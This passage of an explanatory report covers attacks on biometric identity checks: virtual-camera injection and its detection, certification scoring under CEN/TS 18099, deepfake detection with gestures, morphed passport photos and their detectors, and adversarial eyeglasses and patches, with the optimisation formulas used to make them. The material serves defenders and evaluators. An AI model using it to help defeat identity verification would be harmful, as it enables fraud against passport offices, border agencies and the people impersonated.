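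Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, measured how well one delivery defence works alone. The researchers work for Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan whose face recognition system they set out to protect. Their detector examines the camera's behaviour rather than the picture. It sends the camera commands to change its frame size and frame rate, then records how and how quickly it responds, because a physical camera usually needs time to adjust and a software camera often doesn't. The data came from 32,812 browser sessions, 2,812 of them attacks.

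The detector's AUC (area under the curve) was above 0.9. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds, a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator needs. When Kurmankhojayev and colleagues set the detector to miss 10% of attacks, it rejected 14.6% of genuine sessions. That rose to 68.3% when it was set to miss 1% of attacks, and to 91.7% when it was set to miss 0.1%.

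The 91.7% figure is based on little data. The researchers kept a fifth of the sessions for testing, including about 562 attacks, and 0.1% of 562 is less than one attack. The mix of devices is another weakness, because about 35% of the Windows sessions were attacks but only 4% of the Android ones. A model that could infer the operating system from the camera's behaviour might score well partly for that reason. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues propose running the detector at a lenient setting and adding other checks to catch what it misses. Their results support this, since few services could turn away two-thirds of their honest users.

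### Finding an attack, repeating it and scoring it

The test begins with a document called the security target, which describes the product, the threats it should withstand and its defences. The developer may write it, but the evaluator must approve it and also try attacks it doesn't list.

The evaluator first uses simple content to try to find a delivery method that works. If none works in the time allowed, the evaluator doesn't have to make any fakes. If one does, the evaluator sends different kinds of fakes through it. An attack that succeeds once counts as "identified", and one that the evaluator then repeats counts as "exploited".

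The evaluator next rates how difficult the attack was, using a points system adapted from smart card security tests. The evaluator scores each of seven factors twice, once for the work of finding the attack and once for repeating it under real conditions. The table shows the scores for an imaginary attack by a well-equipped team.

| Factor | Situation | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over 25 working days to find, under three to repeat | 10 | 4 |
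| Expertise | Several kinds of expert to find, one to repeat | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents to find, public information to repeat | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | Very expensive or hard to obtain | 4 | 6 |
| Access to the product | Moderately difficult | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | Photos from the web | 0 | 0 |
| Human supervision | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **41** | **25** | **16** |

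A high total means a difficult attack, so vendors should worry about low totals. Getting an image of the victim's face adds no points, because ISO/IEC classes ordinary face images and voice recordings as easy to collect without meeting the person. An operator watching remotely would add five points in all. If a guard stood beside the user and checked thoroughly, the evaluator could mark the attack "not practical" and exclude it.

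### Three assurance levels

The draft sorts attacks into bands by their total points: no rating (0 to 9), basic (10 to 19), enhanced basic (20 to 29), moderate or substantial (30 to 39) and high (40 and above). A product can be tested at one of three levels, each with its own minimum effort.

| Level | Delivery methods tried | Types of fake tried | Working time | Attacks the product must withstand |
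|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | Self-assessment, or two to three days at a laboratory | Up to 19 points |
| Substantial | At least 2 | At least 10 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| High | At least 3 | At least 15 | At least 30 person-days | All practical attacks, including those of 40 points and above |

At the Basic level, the developer can declare that the product meets a list of technical requirements, and no one has to attack it. At the other two levels, a product fails if the evaluator succeeds with even one attack within the range it must withstand. The imaginary attack scored 41, so a product vulnerable to it could still pass at Substantial. ISO/IEC call such a weakness a residual risk.

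In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of the American laboratory iBeta recalls that the second level covers attacks of up to 39 points and the third those of up to 49. The draft has the same limit of 39 but no ceiling at 49, so an attack worth 55 points would fail a product at High under the draft but not under Yambay's version. Yambay was speaking from memory, so the written text is more reliable.

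An attack's score falls as tools improve. If the equipment in the imaginary attack became merely specialised, it would earn two points for finding the attack and four for repeating it. The total would drop from 41 to 37, and the same product would fail at Substantial. Yambay regards this as a strength of the method, because the scoring can keep up with technology. However, certificates also go out of date, so a buyer should check when the laboratory tested the product.

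### One repeatable break against an error rate

DHS made many attacks and calculated the share that succeeded. Under CEN/TS 18099, the evaluator looks for any attack that works and can be repeated. The draft requires a BPCER, or the corresponding rate for a complete recognition system, but defines no APCER. ISO/IEC state that showing that an attack is repeatable doesn't take many injections or test subjects.

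Suppose that an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts. That rate is within the 3% limit that DHS used in its first demonstration. Under the injection method, however, two successes are enough to fail the product if the attack's score falls within the tested range. An evaluator has about a 2% chance of getting at least two successes in ten attempts, and about a 60% chance in a hundred.

The stricter rule makes sense for injection. A person with a mask must stand in front of a camera for each attempt, but software can send a fake video repeatedly. If nothing limits the number of tries, a thousand attempts at a 2% success rate would produce about 20 successes. Many delivery methods also either work or don't, so a precise error rate adds little once an evaluator has found one that works.

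A pass shows only that a particular team, with perhaps 30 person-days, did not find a practical attack. A better team or a longer search might find one, and no confidence interval accounts for that possibility. Carta, who edited the specification, also notes that no system is invulnerable.

The laboratory does measure errors on honest users in a conventional way. It must carry out at least 300 genuine transactions and compare the result with the developer's claim. The draft recommends a BPCER of no more than 15%, three times the 5% limit in the DHS rally, so a product could earn a certificate while rejecting one honest applicant in seven.

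### Laboratories and certificates in late 2026

Several laboratories now sell these tests, among them BixeLab in Australia, CLR Labs in France and Ingenium in Britain. iBeta joined them in June 2026 and announced it in the sponsored post that quotes Yambay. In September, Mayhew (2026) reported in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* that the number of qualified laboratories was still rising. That month, in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, Burt (2026) counted eight vendors that had passed an independent assessment.

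BixeLab's results are all good. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that Idemia Public Security's defences stopped every attack in October 2026. This doesn't conflict with the DHS rally, where an Idemia liveness check let through 3.3% of presentation attacks, because the BixeLab test used different attacks. The vendor Oz Forensics reported an APCER and a BPCER of zero on the web, Android and iPhones after a BixeLab evaluation from May to August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*.

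The vendor Aware released more numbers. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that BixeLab made 600 injection attempts with ten types of fake and four delivery methods, and none succeeded. If the laboratory spread them evenly, each type of fake had 60 attempts, and by the rule of three its true success rate could be as high as 5%. Each combination of fake and delivery method had only 15 attempts, so its true success rate could be as high as about 18%. The result suits the specification's aim of finding a repeatable break, but it can't support a claim that the product stops 99.9% of attacks.

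CLR Labs certified the French company Unissey at the Substantial level (Biometric Update, *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification*). Keyless, which CLR Labs also tested, describes itself as the first company certified at High (Biometric Update, *Keyless high-level biometric IAD test by CLR Labs first in deepfake protection*). ShareID reached High in September 2026 (Liang, 2026, *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*), and Persona (2026) announced in November that its Android software had too. Injection is generally easier on a computer than on a phone, so an Android certificate is weak evidence that a website resists it.

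A system can also pass without having its ability to recognise fakes tested. iProov (2026), a British vendor, describes a 40-day evaluation by Ingenium at a level that the laboratory places above the European High. The evaluators could not get any delivery method to work, so they sent no fakes. Blocking delivery is a good result, and the BPCER was only 1.3%, but the evaluation offers no evidence on whether iProov's software would recognise a deepfake if someone later found a way to deliver one.

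Vendors normally pay for certification and presumably paid for all these evaluations. iProov says it submitted its own product. The published results are all passes, which is unsurprising because the draft lets the developer decide whether to release the report. DHS at least published the failures under code names. A buyer can't tell from these certificates how many products failed, or how many attempts a successful vendor needed.

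Carta edits the European specification, leads the project for the international one, and also directs CLR Labs, which sells the tests. Few people know more about injection attacks, but the laboratory benefits when regulators make the tests compulsory.

### European rules and the international standard

According to Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing*, a 2025 EU regulation requires assessors of remote identity checks to use TS 119 461, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). That standard refers to CEN/TS 18099 for injection tests.

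The rules affect qualified trust service providers, which issue legally recognised electronic signatures and similar credentials. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* gives 21 May 2026 as their deadline for complying with eIDAS 2.0, the EU's revised identity regulation. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for testing presentation attacks, injection attacks and face matching under the ETSI rules.

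These tests also affect the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for proving identity online. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798*, adopted on 7 April 2026, covers people who sign up remotely with an electronic ID that offers only "substantial" assurance of who they are. They need additional checks to reach "high" assurance, and Biometric Update reports that the technology for those checks needs High-level certification against injection attacks.

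The specification may not be ready for the law to rely on it so heavily. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can’t wait for biometrics security standards completion* cites a report in which government agencies found that the specification needs more technical detail and that its loosely worded requirements make results hard to compare. Two laboratories could both follow the text but attack a product with very different levels of skill. CEN approved the specification only provisionally, for an initial three years, and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard.

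The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is further behind. A joint group of cybersecurity and biometrics specialists received a first working draft in April 2025, and the comment period closed that June (ISO/IEC, 2025). A year later, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed the project as a working draft. iBeta expects publication in 2027. The specialists are discussing a minimum list of delivery methods that every laboratory would have to try, which would address part of the agencies' criticism. A separate proposal, described in BSI's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would standardize tests of deepfake detection.

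### The Brno gesture experiment

Certificates rarely show which defence stopped an attack. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) examines one common defence, asking the user to move. A live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, so checking that the head turned is not enough. The researchers, at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, wanted to know whether movement makes the fake easier to detect. The university funded the work, and the Czech education ministry supported the computing resources.

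Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions. Each recorded six as themselves and 12 as an attacker, using a program that swapped their face for someone else's. Half of the attacks used a program called DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion, and the volunteers impersonated 24 people in all. In every session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five, six or nine actions in random order. An existing deepfake detector scored the video. Its developers had not trained it on either program.

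The detector's AUC was 0.878 when the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 across the actions. Of the 2,592 possible pairings of the 72 attack sessions with the 36 genuine ones, the detector ranked roughly 316 wrongly when the volunteers held still and 31 when they moved. The average AUC for the actions stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 when any one volunteer was left out.

Movement may not deserve all the credit. The moving score averages several stretches of video and the still score uses only one, so the extra footage alone could have helped. A longer period of holding still would have separated the two effects. The results for individual gestures, which compare shorter stretches, show smaller gains:

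| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions combined | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering part of the face with a hand did worse than holding still against FaceFusion. This was the only one of the eight comparisons with holding still whose 95% interval excluded zero, and Firc and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They ran FaceFusion with a feature that leaves objects in front of the face unaltered, which probably removed the glitches a hand would otherwise cause, but they did not check this by repeating the test without the feature. The result is still a useful warning, because face covering had looked effective against older programs.

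Face-covering actions also gave the best evidence from timing. Attackers typically took about a second longer than genuine users to complete an action, and response time alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.732 for whole sessions and 0.800 for face-covering actions. Much of the delay may come from the face-swap software, so a faster computer could shorten it.

The complete system, which combined several detectors and required the user to complete every action, missed two of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). If both missed attacks came from the same program, that program's APCER was 5.6%. The researchers also discarded sessions in which someone ran out of time and did not record how many. DHS counted such failures against a system when the user was genuine, so the BPCER could be higher under that rule.

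Four errors in 36 sessions would be compatible with a true BPCER from about 3% to 26% even if the sessions were independent, which they were not, because the same six people recorded all of them. The volunteers also came from one broad ethnic group, and four of the six were in their twenties. If the detector handles darker skin, glasses or an unsteady hand badly, this experiment could easily have missed it.

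## Blended passport photos and the programs that look for them

A morph is a photo that blends two people's faces. One of them, the accomplice, uses it to apply for a passport in their own name, and the passport office issues a genuine document that both people can use. The deception starts with the application, whereas masks and injected videos have to work while a system is checking someone.

Ngan and Grother (2025) wrote *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* for NIST to guide passport offices and border agencies that are considering morph detectors. They trace academic work on the attack to *The Magic Passport*, a 2014 paper by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni.

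### Why one photo can match two people

Recognition software accepts two photos as the same person if their embeddings point in similar enough directions for the score to pass the threshold. Two strangers usually have embeddings nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to 0. Suppose that the morph's embedding points exactly midway between theirs. If the angle between the two people is θ, the morph is only θ/2 away from each, and its score with each of them is:

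cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ) / 2)

For embeddings at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the score is √0.5, or about 0.71. A morph of two people whom the software rates as not at all similar could therefore score about 0.71 with each of them.

Scores at a real gate would be lower, because a live face never looks exactly like an older photo. The table uses invented scores for two people, A and B, and a threshold of 0.40. The last column again assumes the morph lies midway between the two original photos, which score 0.10 with each other.

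| Face at the gate | Score with A's photo | Score with B's photo | Score with the morph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The gate accepts both people when the passport contains the morph, but if it contained an ordinary photo of one of them, the gate would reject the other by a wide margin. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would stop both people using the morph, but it would also stop an honest traveller whose nine-year-old photo scores 0.55.

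Christoph Busch, a computer scientist at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences, gave the same explanation to a German parliamentary committee, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 103. Sitzung* (2020). Recognition software has to tolerate some change in a face, so a morph scores high when compared with either of the people blended into it. Busch said that, as far as he knew, every product then used for automated face recognition at the borders of Europe's Schengen area was vulnerable.

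Better recognition software has not solved the problem. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes a 2026 workshop at which Mei Ngan compared algorithms from five leading developers. Over seven years, the algorithms had come to miss far fewer genuine matches but had become only slightly less vulnerable to morphs, if at all. Geometry may explain this. Training pushes strangers' embeddings apart, but even when two embeddings are at right angles, a point midway between them is only 45 degrees from each. NIST hopes morphs will become less of a problem if developers can make software that tells twins apart, presumably because such software would have to detect much finer differences.

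A morph also has to convince people. Morphing programs can blend any two faces, but Ngan and Grother expect an alert official to notice a blend of a man and a woman. The most effective morphs combine people of the same sex and similar age and race, so that each can plausibly claim the photo as their own. Malay Mail (2020) reports that researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics successfully morphed unrelated people, and that limited similarity, such as eyes that line up, was enough.

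### The Peng! Collective's passport

In September 2018, the German magazine Spiegel reported that a member of the Peng! Collective, a group of activist artists, had obtained a German passport using a morphed photo. VICE's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women* gives her account under the pseudonym Billie Hoffmann. She applied at a local government office in Berlin with a photo that was half her and half Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The office approved the application, and Hoffmann said officials never mentioned fraud.

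The passport was part of Mask.ID, an art project that protested against government collections of biometric data. Germany's federal cultural fund had paid for the project. In 2010, 12 members of a Czech group, Ztohoven, had similarly merged their ID photos and lived under one another's names.

The German interior ministry told VICE that the law prohibits using passport photos to commit crimes and that authorities examine individual photos when this happens. The ministry considered the Peng! passport an isolated case that did not undermine German passports in general, because there had been no "systematic manipulation of photos".

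The case shows that a passport office accepted a morph, but not that two people could travel on the resulting passport. In *Mask.ID*, the group says only that Mogherini and its member can "theoretically" do so. A second stage of the project invited Europeans to merge their photos with those of migrants, and *Laws against morphing* (2020) says it is unclear whether anyone ever crossed a border that way. The ministry's answer was still too reassuring, because Hoffmann needed only a photo she had prepared at home, and any other passport applicant could have brought one too.

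Germany has since changed its rules, but Peng! probably wasn't the reason. An internal memo, the Bundeskanzleramt's *Kleine Anfrage der Fraktion DIE LINKE* (2020), dates the first consultation between ministries on the new law to 29 August 2018, more than three weeks before Spiegel's report. The first draft may have treated photos differently from the version the cabinet approved in June 2020, which explicitly targeted morphs.

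The government first planned to allow only photos taken at the passport office under staff supervision. Photo retailers objected, and the final law lets applicants either have the photo taken at the office or have a photographer take it and send the file there over a secure channel, according to the Bundesregierung's *Effectively preventing manipulation*. Applicants may no longer bring their own photos. The law dates from December 2020, but the photo rules took effect only on 1 May 2025, and offices accepted printed photos until the end of July 2025.

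### NIST's continuing test

NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018. According to *FRVT MORPH* (2020), the test stays open indefinitely, so developers can submit software whenever it is ready. NIST runs the software on images that developers have never seen. Some are obviously flawed morphs from a public website, and others show almost no visible trace of blending. NIST has also recently added morphs made by two methods based on diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators.

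NIST last updated its *FATE MORPH* results page in January 2026, adding a new algorithm from the German company secunet. The page lists separate measures for recognition software and morph detectors.

For recognition software, the main measure is the *mated morph presentation match rate*, or **MMPMR**. This is the share of morphs that match both of the people in them:

MMPMR = morphs whose lower score is above the threshold / all morphs tested

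At a threshold of 0.40, a morph that scores 0.56 with one person and 0.54 with the other counts towards the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), but one that scores 0.72 and 0.31 doesn't, because only one of the two people could use the passport. NIST sets the threshold so that photos of two different people match once in 10,000 comparisons. It also reports the software's false non-match rate on ordinary photos.

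The MMPMR applies to one recognition program at a time, but an attacker may not know which program a border uses. ISO/IEC 20059, an international standard published in 2025, therefore includes a broader measure, Morphing Attack Potential, which counts how many morphs match both people repeatedly and on several programs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* also covers this measure.

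Two error rates describe a detector:

- The *morphing attack classification error rate*, or **MACER**, is the share of morphs that the detector wrongly classifies as ordinary photos.
- The *bona fide sample classification error rate*, or **BSCER**, is the share of ordinary photos that it wrongly classifies as morphs.

Morph detectors have two error rates: the share of morphs they miss and the share of genuine photos they wrongly flag (BSCER). These correspond to the APCER and BPCER of liveness checks. NIST's main table ranks detectors by the share of morphs they miss when BSCER is fixed at 0.3%.

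A morph gets through only if it matches both people and goes undetected. If 90% of morphs matched both people, a detector missed 28% of morphs, and the two outcomes were independent, about 25% would get through. The outcomes may well not be independent, because a crude morph is probably easier to detect and less likely to match.

### Detectors with and without a trusted photo

A *single-image detector* examines only the suspect photo, which may be all a passport office has when a new applicant sends one in. It searches the image for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or unnatural edges around the irises and nostrils. A *differential detector* also uses a photo known to be genuine, such as one that a border gate has just taken of the traveller. It compares the two, usually with technology borrowed from face recognition, to check whether the suspect photo also contains someone else's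 features.

NIST summarized the best results in August 2025. The detection rates below are for detectors that wrongly flag 1% of ordinary photos.

| Detector | Morphs from familiar software | Morphs from unfamiliar software |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image | Up to 100% | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | 72–90% | 72–90% |

"Familiar" means the developers trained the detector on examples from the same morphing software. NIST gave a single range for differential detectors because their performance varied much less between programs.

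The 100% figure is of limited use to a passport office, which can't choose attackers' software. Different programs leave different traces, and a detector trained on one set may miss another. Retouching a morph, or printing and scanning it, can also remove many of the traces. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 slide set by Grother, Ngan and Watson, calls detection from a single image impossible when the attacker hides the traces.

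Differential detectors are harder to fool because retouching the skin doesn't remove the second person's features, without which the morph would be useless to that person. The extra photo also allows attempts at *demorphing*, or reconstructing the other face. If a morph's embedding is roughly the sum of A's and B's, subtracting A's leaves something close to B's. Working systems are more complicated and try to produce a picture, which could show border police whom to look for. NIST has added a separate test for these systems.

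These detectors depend on the quality of the second, live photo, and ageing, injury or plastic surgery can make an honest traveller look suspicious. The live photo may also be open to attack. In a 2026 experiment, projected images misled both morph detectors and face recognition. Where gate photos are poor, short videos can be used instead, so that the software can ignore the worst frames. A 2026 competition for video-based detectors received 24 valid entries, and Biometric Update called the results promising.

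The 2026 figures are close to those of the year before. Ngan told the workshop that a leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred photos, and that single-image detectors still had difficulty with unfamiliar morphs. Still, detectors have improved since 2020, when Busch, whose group develops them, told the Bundestag committee that none was good enough for practical use. Ngan now considers the best ones very close to being useful.

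### What to do with an alarm

The usefulness of detection programs depends on how many morphed passport photos there are, which nobody knows. Slovenia detected more than 40 cases between 2020 and late 2022, and Grother and colleagues cite Busch's count of more than 1,000 across the EU. Busch described the known cases as chance finds that came to light because the travellers behaved suspiciously, so the true number could be far higher.

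Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through a set of gates and ten of them carry a morph. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and has a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about seven of the ten and about 1,000 honest travellers. Officers would have to question about 140 honest travellers for every morph they found. This is presumably why Ngan suggested starting "behind the scenes", by letting travellers through and investigating the flagged photos later.

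Ngan and Grother advise agencies to choose a threshold according to their risks and staff. A passport office might set it so that reviewers can handle the daily number of false alarms. For remote applications, it could use a stricter setting and ask anyone flagged to come in person. A morph detector at automatic gates adds to the number of people wrongly stopped, so Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency could compensate by making face matching slightly less strict. That trade-off seems doubtful unless morphs are fairly common, because it makes it easier for an ordinary lookalike to get through with a borrowed passport.

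After an alarm, the guidance recommends collecting several kinds of evidence. Reviewers can look for blending flaws, or for a mole or scar that appears in only one of the photos. The image file may record which program last edited it, although a careful attacker would remove that record. If the applicant has had a passport before, staff can compare the new photo with the old ones. They can also search the whole photo database, where a morph may match two different people with fairly high scores.

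At a border, an officer can take a second, better photo of the traveller and compare the new photo, the gate photo and the passport photo. Suppose the new photo scores 0.90 against the gate photo, so the gate camera is not at fault, but only 0.56 against the photo in a passport issued last year. If honest travellers with passports that recent normally score about 0.75, the low score is evidence of a morph. It would be much weaker evidence if the passport were nine years old.

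### Photos taken under supervision

Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of passports one of the most effective defences. The safest way is to take the photo in front of a trained official and store it directly, so that the applicant never handles the file. Norway and Sweden already did this in 2024, while the United States still accepted photos from applicants.

A photo booth without staff offers less protection. Ngan and Grother point out that it needs a liveness check, because someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph. Using a photographer is also less secure than full supervision by an official. Roland Appel, a consultant who spoke at the 2020 hearing, said that manipulation could not be ruled out in photo studios or in the cloud services that carry their pictures, and called the German law inconsistent for allowing both. Appel was also arguing against a state monopoly on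 photo equipment for passport offices. His objection is still sound, because a dishonest photographer could send a morph, even though an applicant can't easily swap the file after the studio has sent it.

That route is widely used. In June 2026 the German government reported in the Bundestag's *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026) that about 40% of the photos that offices process come from photographers through the cloud. About 4,950 of the 6,500 offices have photo equipment from the state printing company, and a photo taken there costs six euros.

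According to the same answer, the government has no figures on morphs in German documents, because police statistics count suspected cases together with other document forgery. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of the 87,969 forgery cases in 2025 involved a morph, or how well the new rules work.

For new passports, supervising how photos are taken is still a better investment than detecting morphs. A detector that misses 28% of morphs gives an attacker a fair chance of succeeding on the first attempt, and a single-image detector may miss far more. If photos are taken under supervision, the attacker has to bribe an official or tamper with the equipment, which is harder than editing a picture at home. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* argues that digital photos alone are not enough. The institute develops morph detectors, so it has an interest in this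 conclusion, but the argument is reasonable because so many photos still come from studios.

Supervising new photos doesn't affect passports already in circulation. German adults' passports are generally valid for ten years, so some with photos that applicants brought themselves will remain in use until 2035. Germany also can't control how other countries take passport photos. Border agencies will therefore need differential detectors for years, and a second way to settle doubtful cases. Busch recommended comparing the traveller's fingerprints with the two stored in the passport. Officials usually take fingerprints in person, so an accomplice can't easily blend them with someone else's.

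## Eyeglasses and projected images designed to mislead face recognition

An adversarial example can make a model mistake one person for another without containing the other person's features, unlike a morph, which contains features of both people who want to use it. The attacker computes the change from how a model responds to small alterations of its input. The result may be a speckle too faint to notice or a bright pattern on a pair of glasses.

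Wearable patterns are harder for a liveness check to detect than masks or screens. The wearer is a living person in front of a real camera, so a check for paper edges, glare or silicone may find nothing wrong.

### Printed eyeglass frames

The best-known early test appears in *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016). They began with image files and a white-box attack, in which they knew the model's inner workings. When they could alter every pixel of the face, every attempt at evasion and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Such a pattern would not survive printing, because printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by an average of 22.9.

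They therefore confined the changes to the front of a pair of glasses, which covers about 6.5% of the image, and allowed strong colours. To impersonate a person t, a program looks for frame colours r that make this total as small as possible:

Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

L is the loss, a number that falls as the model's confidence score for t rises. The sum covers many photos x of the wearer, so one pattern has to work despite small changes in pose and expression.

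Total variation (TV) penalises abrupt colour changes, which cameras capture poorly. Each pixel adds √(a² + b²), where a and b are its differences from the pixels below and beside it. Differences of 0.3 and 0.4 add 0.5, and differences a tenth as large add 0.05.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours the printer can't produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and every printable colour. If the pixel's colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties.

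The program starts with frames of a single colour, calculates how to change each pixel's colour to lower the total, makes a small change in that direction and repeats. For evasion, it reverses the first term to make the model less likely to identify the wearer correctly.

Three of the four authors wore the printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The researchers took 30 to 50 photos per session. They had trained two networks, one to recognise ten people and the other 143, and both groups included the three wearers.

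| Wearer | People the network knew | Evasion | Person impersonated | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

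Without a threshold, the network outputs the most likely person among those it was trained to recognize, however low its confidence. The last column counts only photos in which the network's confidence in the target passed a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90. At those settings, the networks still accepted about 92% of ordinary photos correctly, so the last column better reflects what an operator would face.

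The percentages look more precise than they are, because photos of one person in one pair of glasses are nearly repeats of each other. The impersonation test had only six pairings of wearer and target, and four of them worked. Even if the pairings were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 96%.

The standard frames never hid wearer C from the ten-person network, and the 80% in the table comes from larger frames. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with C, the only one of its ten people who wore them in the training photos. A pattern's success can depend on chance features of the training photos like this one, which an attacker without access to them could not foresee.

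### Why small changes add up

The usual explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that an attacker may shift each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise the pixels with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, because every shift then pushes the score in the same direction. If the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by:

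ε × m × n

If an image has 10,000 pixels, the weights average 0.01 in size and each pixel shifts by 0.01, the score changes by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 1. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a shift of 0.01 is only two or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and few people would see it. But if the model's threshold is 0.5, changing the score by 1 can turn a confident rejection into a confident match.

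Random changes of the same size have far less effect, because most of the increases and decreases cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, the typical movement is ε × m × √n, which here is 0.01, a hundred times smaller. A model can therefore work well on grainy camera images and still fail against a much less visible pattern computed to mislead it.

The arithmetic also shows why the glasses had to be colourful. An attacker who controls 6.5% of the 10,000 pixels can change only 650. To move the score by 1, the attacker must shift each of them by about 0.15, fifteen times as much as before.

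A neural network has no single weight for each pixel. The attacker uses the gradient instead, a list of how quickly the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues' method takes one step in the worst direction:

r = ε × sign(gradient)

A network that reads handwritten digits misread 89.4% of images altered by this method, with changes large enough to see. After the network was also trained on such images, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% and 90%. This supports the view that the direction of the change matters more than its size.

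Researchers disagree about whether deep networks are linear enough for the explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave very non-linearly even close to an ordinary image, and more so in adversarial directions than in random ones. The formula, which is exact for a linear model, is therefore only a rough guide to a deep one. The attacks don't depend on the explanation being right. The program that designed the glasses recalculated the gradient at every step, so it could also follow a non-linear response.

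### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker rarely has a copy of the model inside a commercial camera. One alternative is *transfer*, in which the attacker computes a pattern on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, define transferability as a changed input's capacity to affect models other than the one used to make it. According to *FACESEC* (2021), knowing how the target network is built helps an attacker significantly more than knowing which photos its developers trained it on.

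In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether evasion patterns computed on three publicly known models also worked against a commercial face recognition camera. Each volunteer held a phone showing the pattern near the mouth. For each method, five volunteers tried five patterns five times each, for a total of 125 attempts. The best method made the camera give the wrong identity in 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods.

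The best method included the penalty for abrupt colour changes. On the real camera, the version without it succeeded in 48% of attempts, ten fewer out of 125. That difference is too small to show that the penalty helps, but the result doesn't support dropping it. Leonenkova and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary on a phone screen because nobody has to print the pattern, and that dropping it helps transfer. They also report that a blank screen or a random pattern leaves the person recognisable, but they give no success rate for these controls.

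The other way is to query the target repeatedly, changing the input a little each time and keeping the changes that help. Sharif and colleagues did this in 2016 with a commercial service that they had trained to recognise ten people. The service returned its three most likely matches with confidence scores. They altered only the glasses in image files and tried four impersonations three times each. All succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. They never printed those glasses, so the result is little evidence of whether the attack would work on a camera.

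Hiding the confidence scores makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) describes a method that needs only the model's final decisions.

Attackers can also combine queries with transfer by querying a model of their own, which won't lock them out, and then using the finished pattern against another model. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, made a grey forehead patch this way. They sent about 10,000 queries to the ArcFace model, then tested the patch on FaceNet. The table shows how often each type of patch lowered the score for two photos of the same person below the threshold, in tests on image files from a standard collection.

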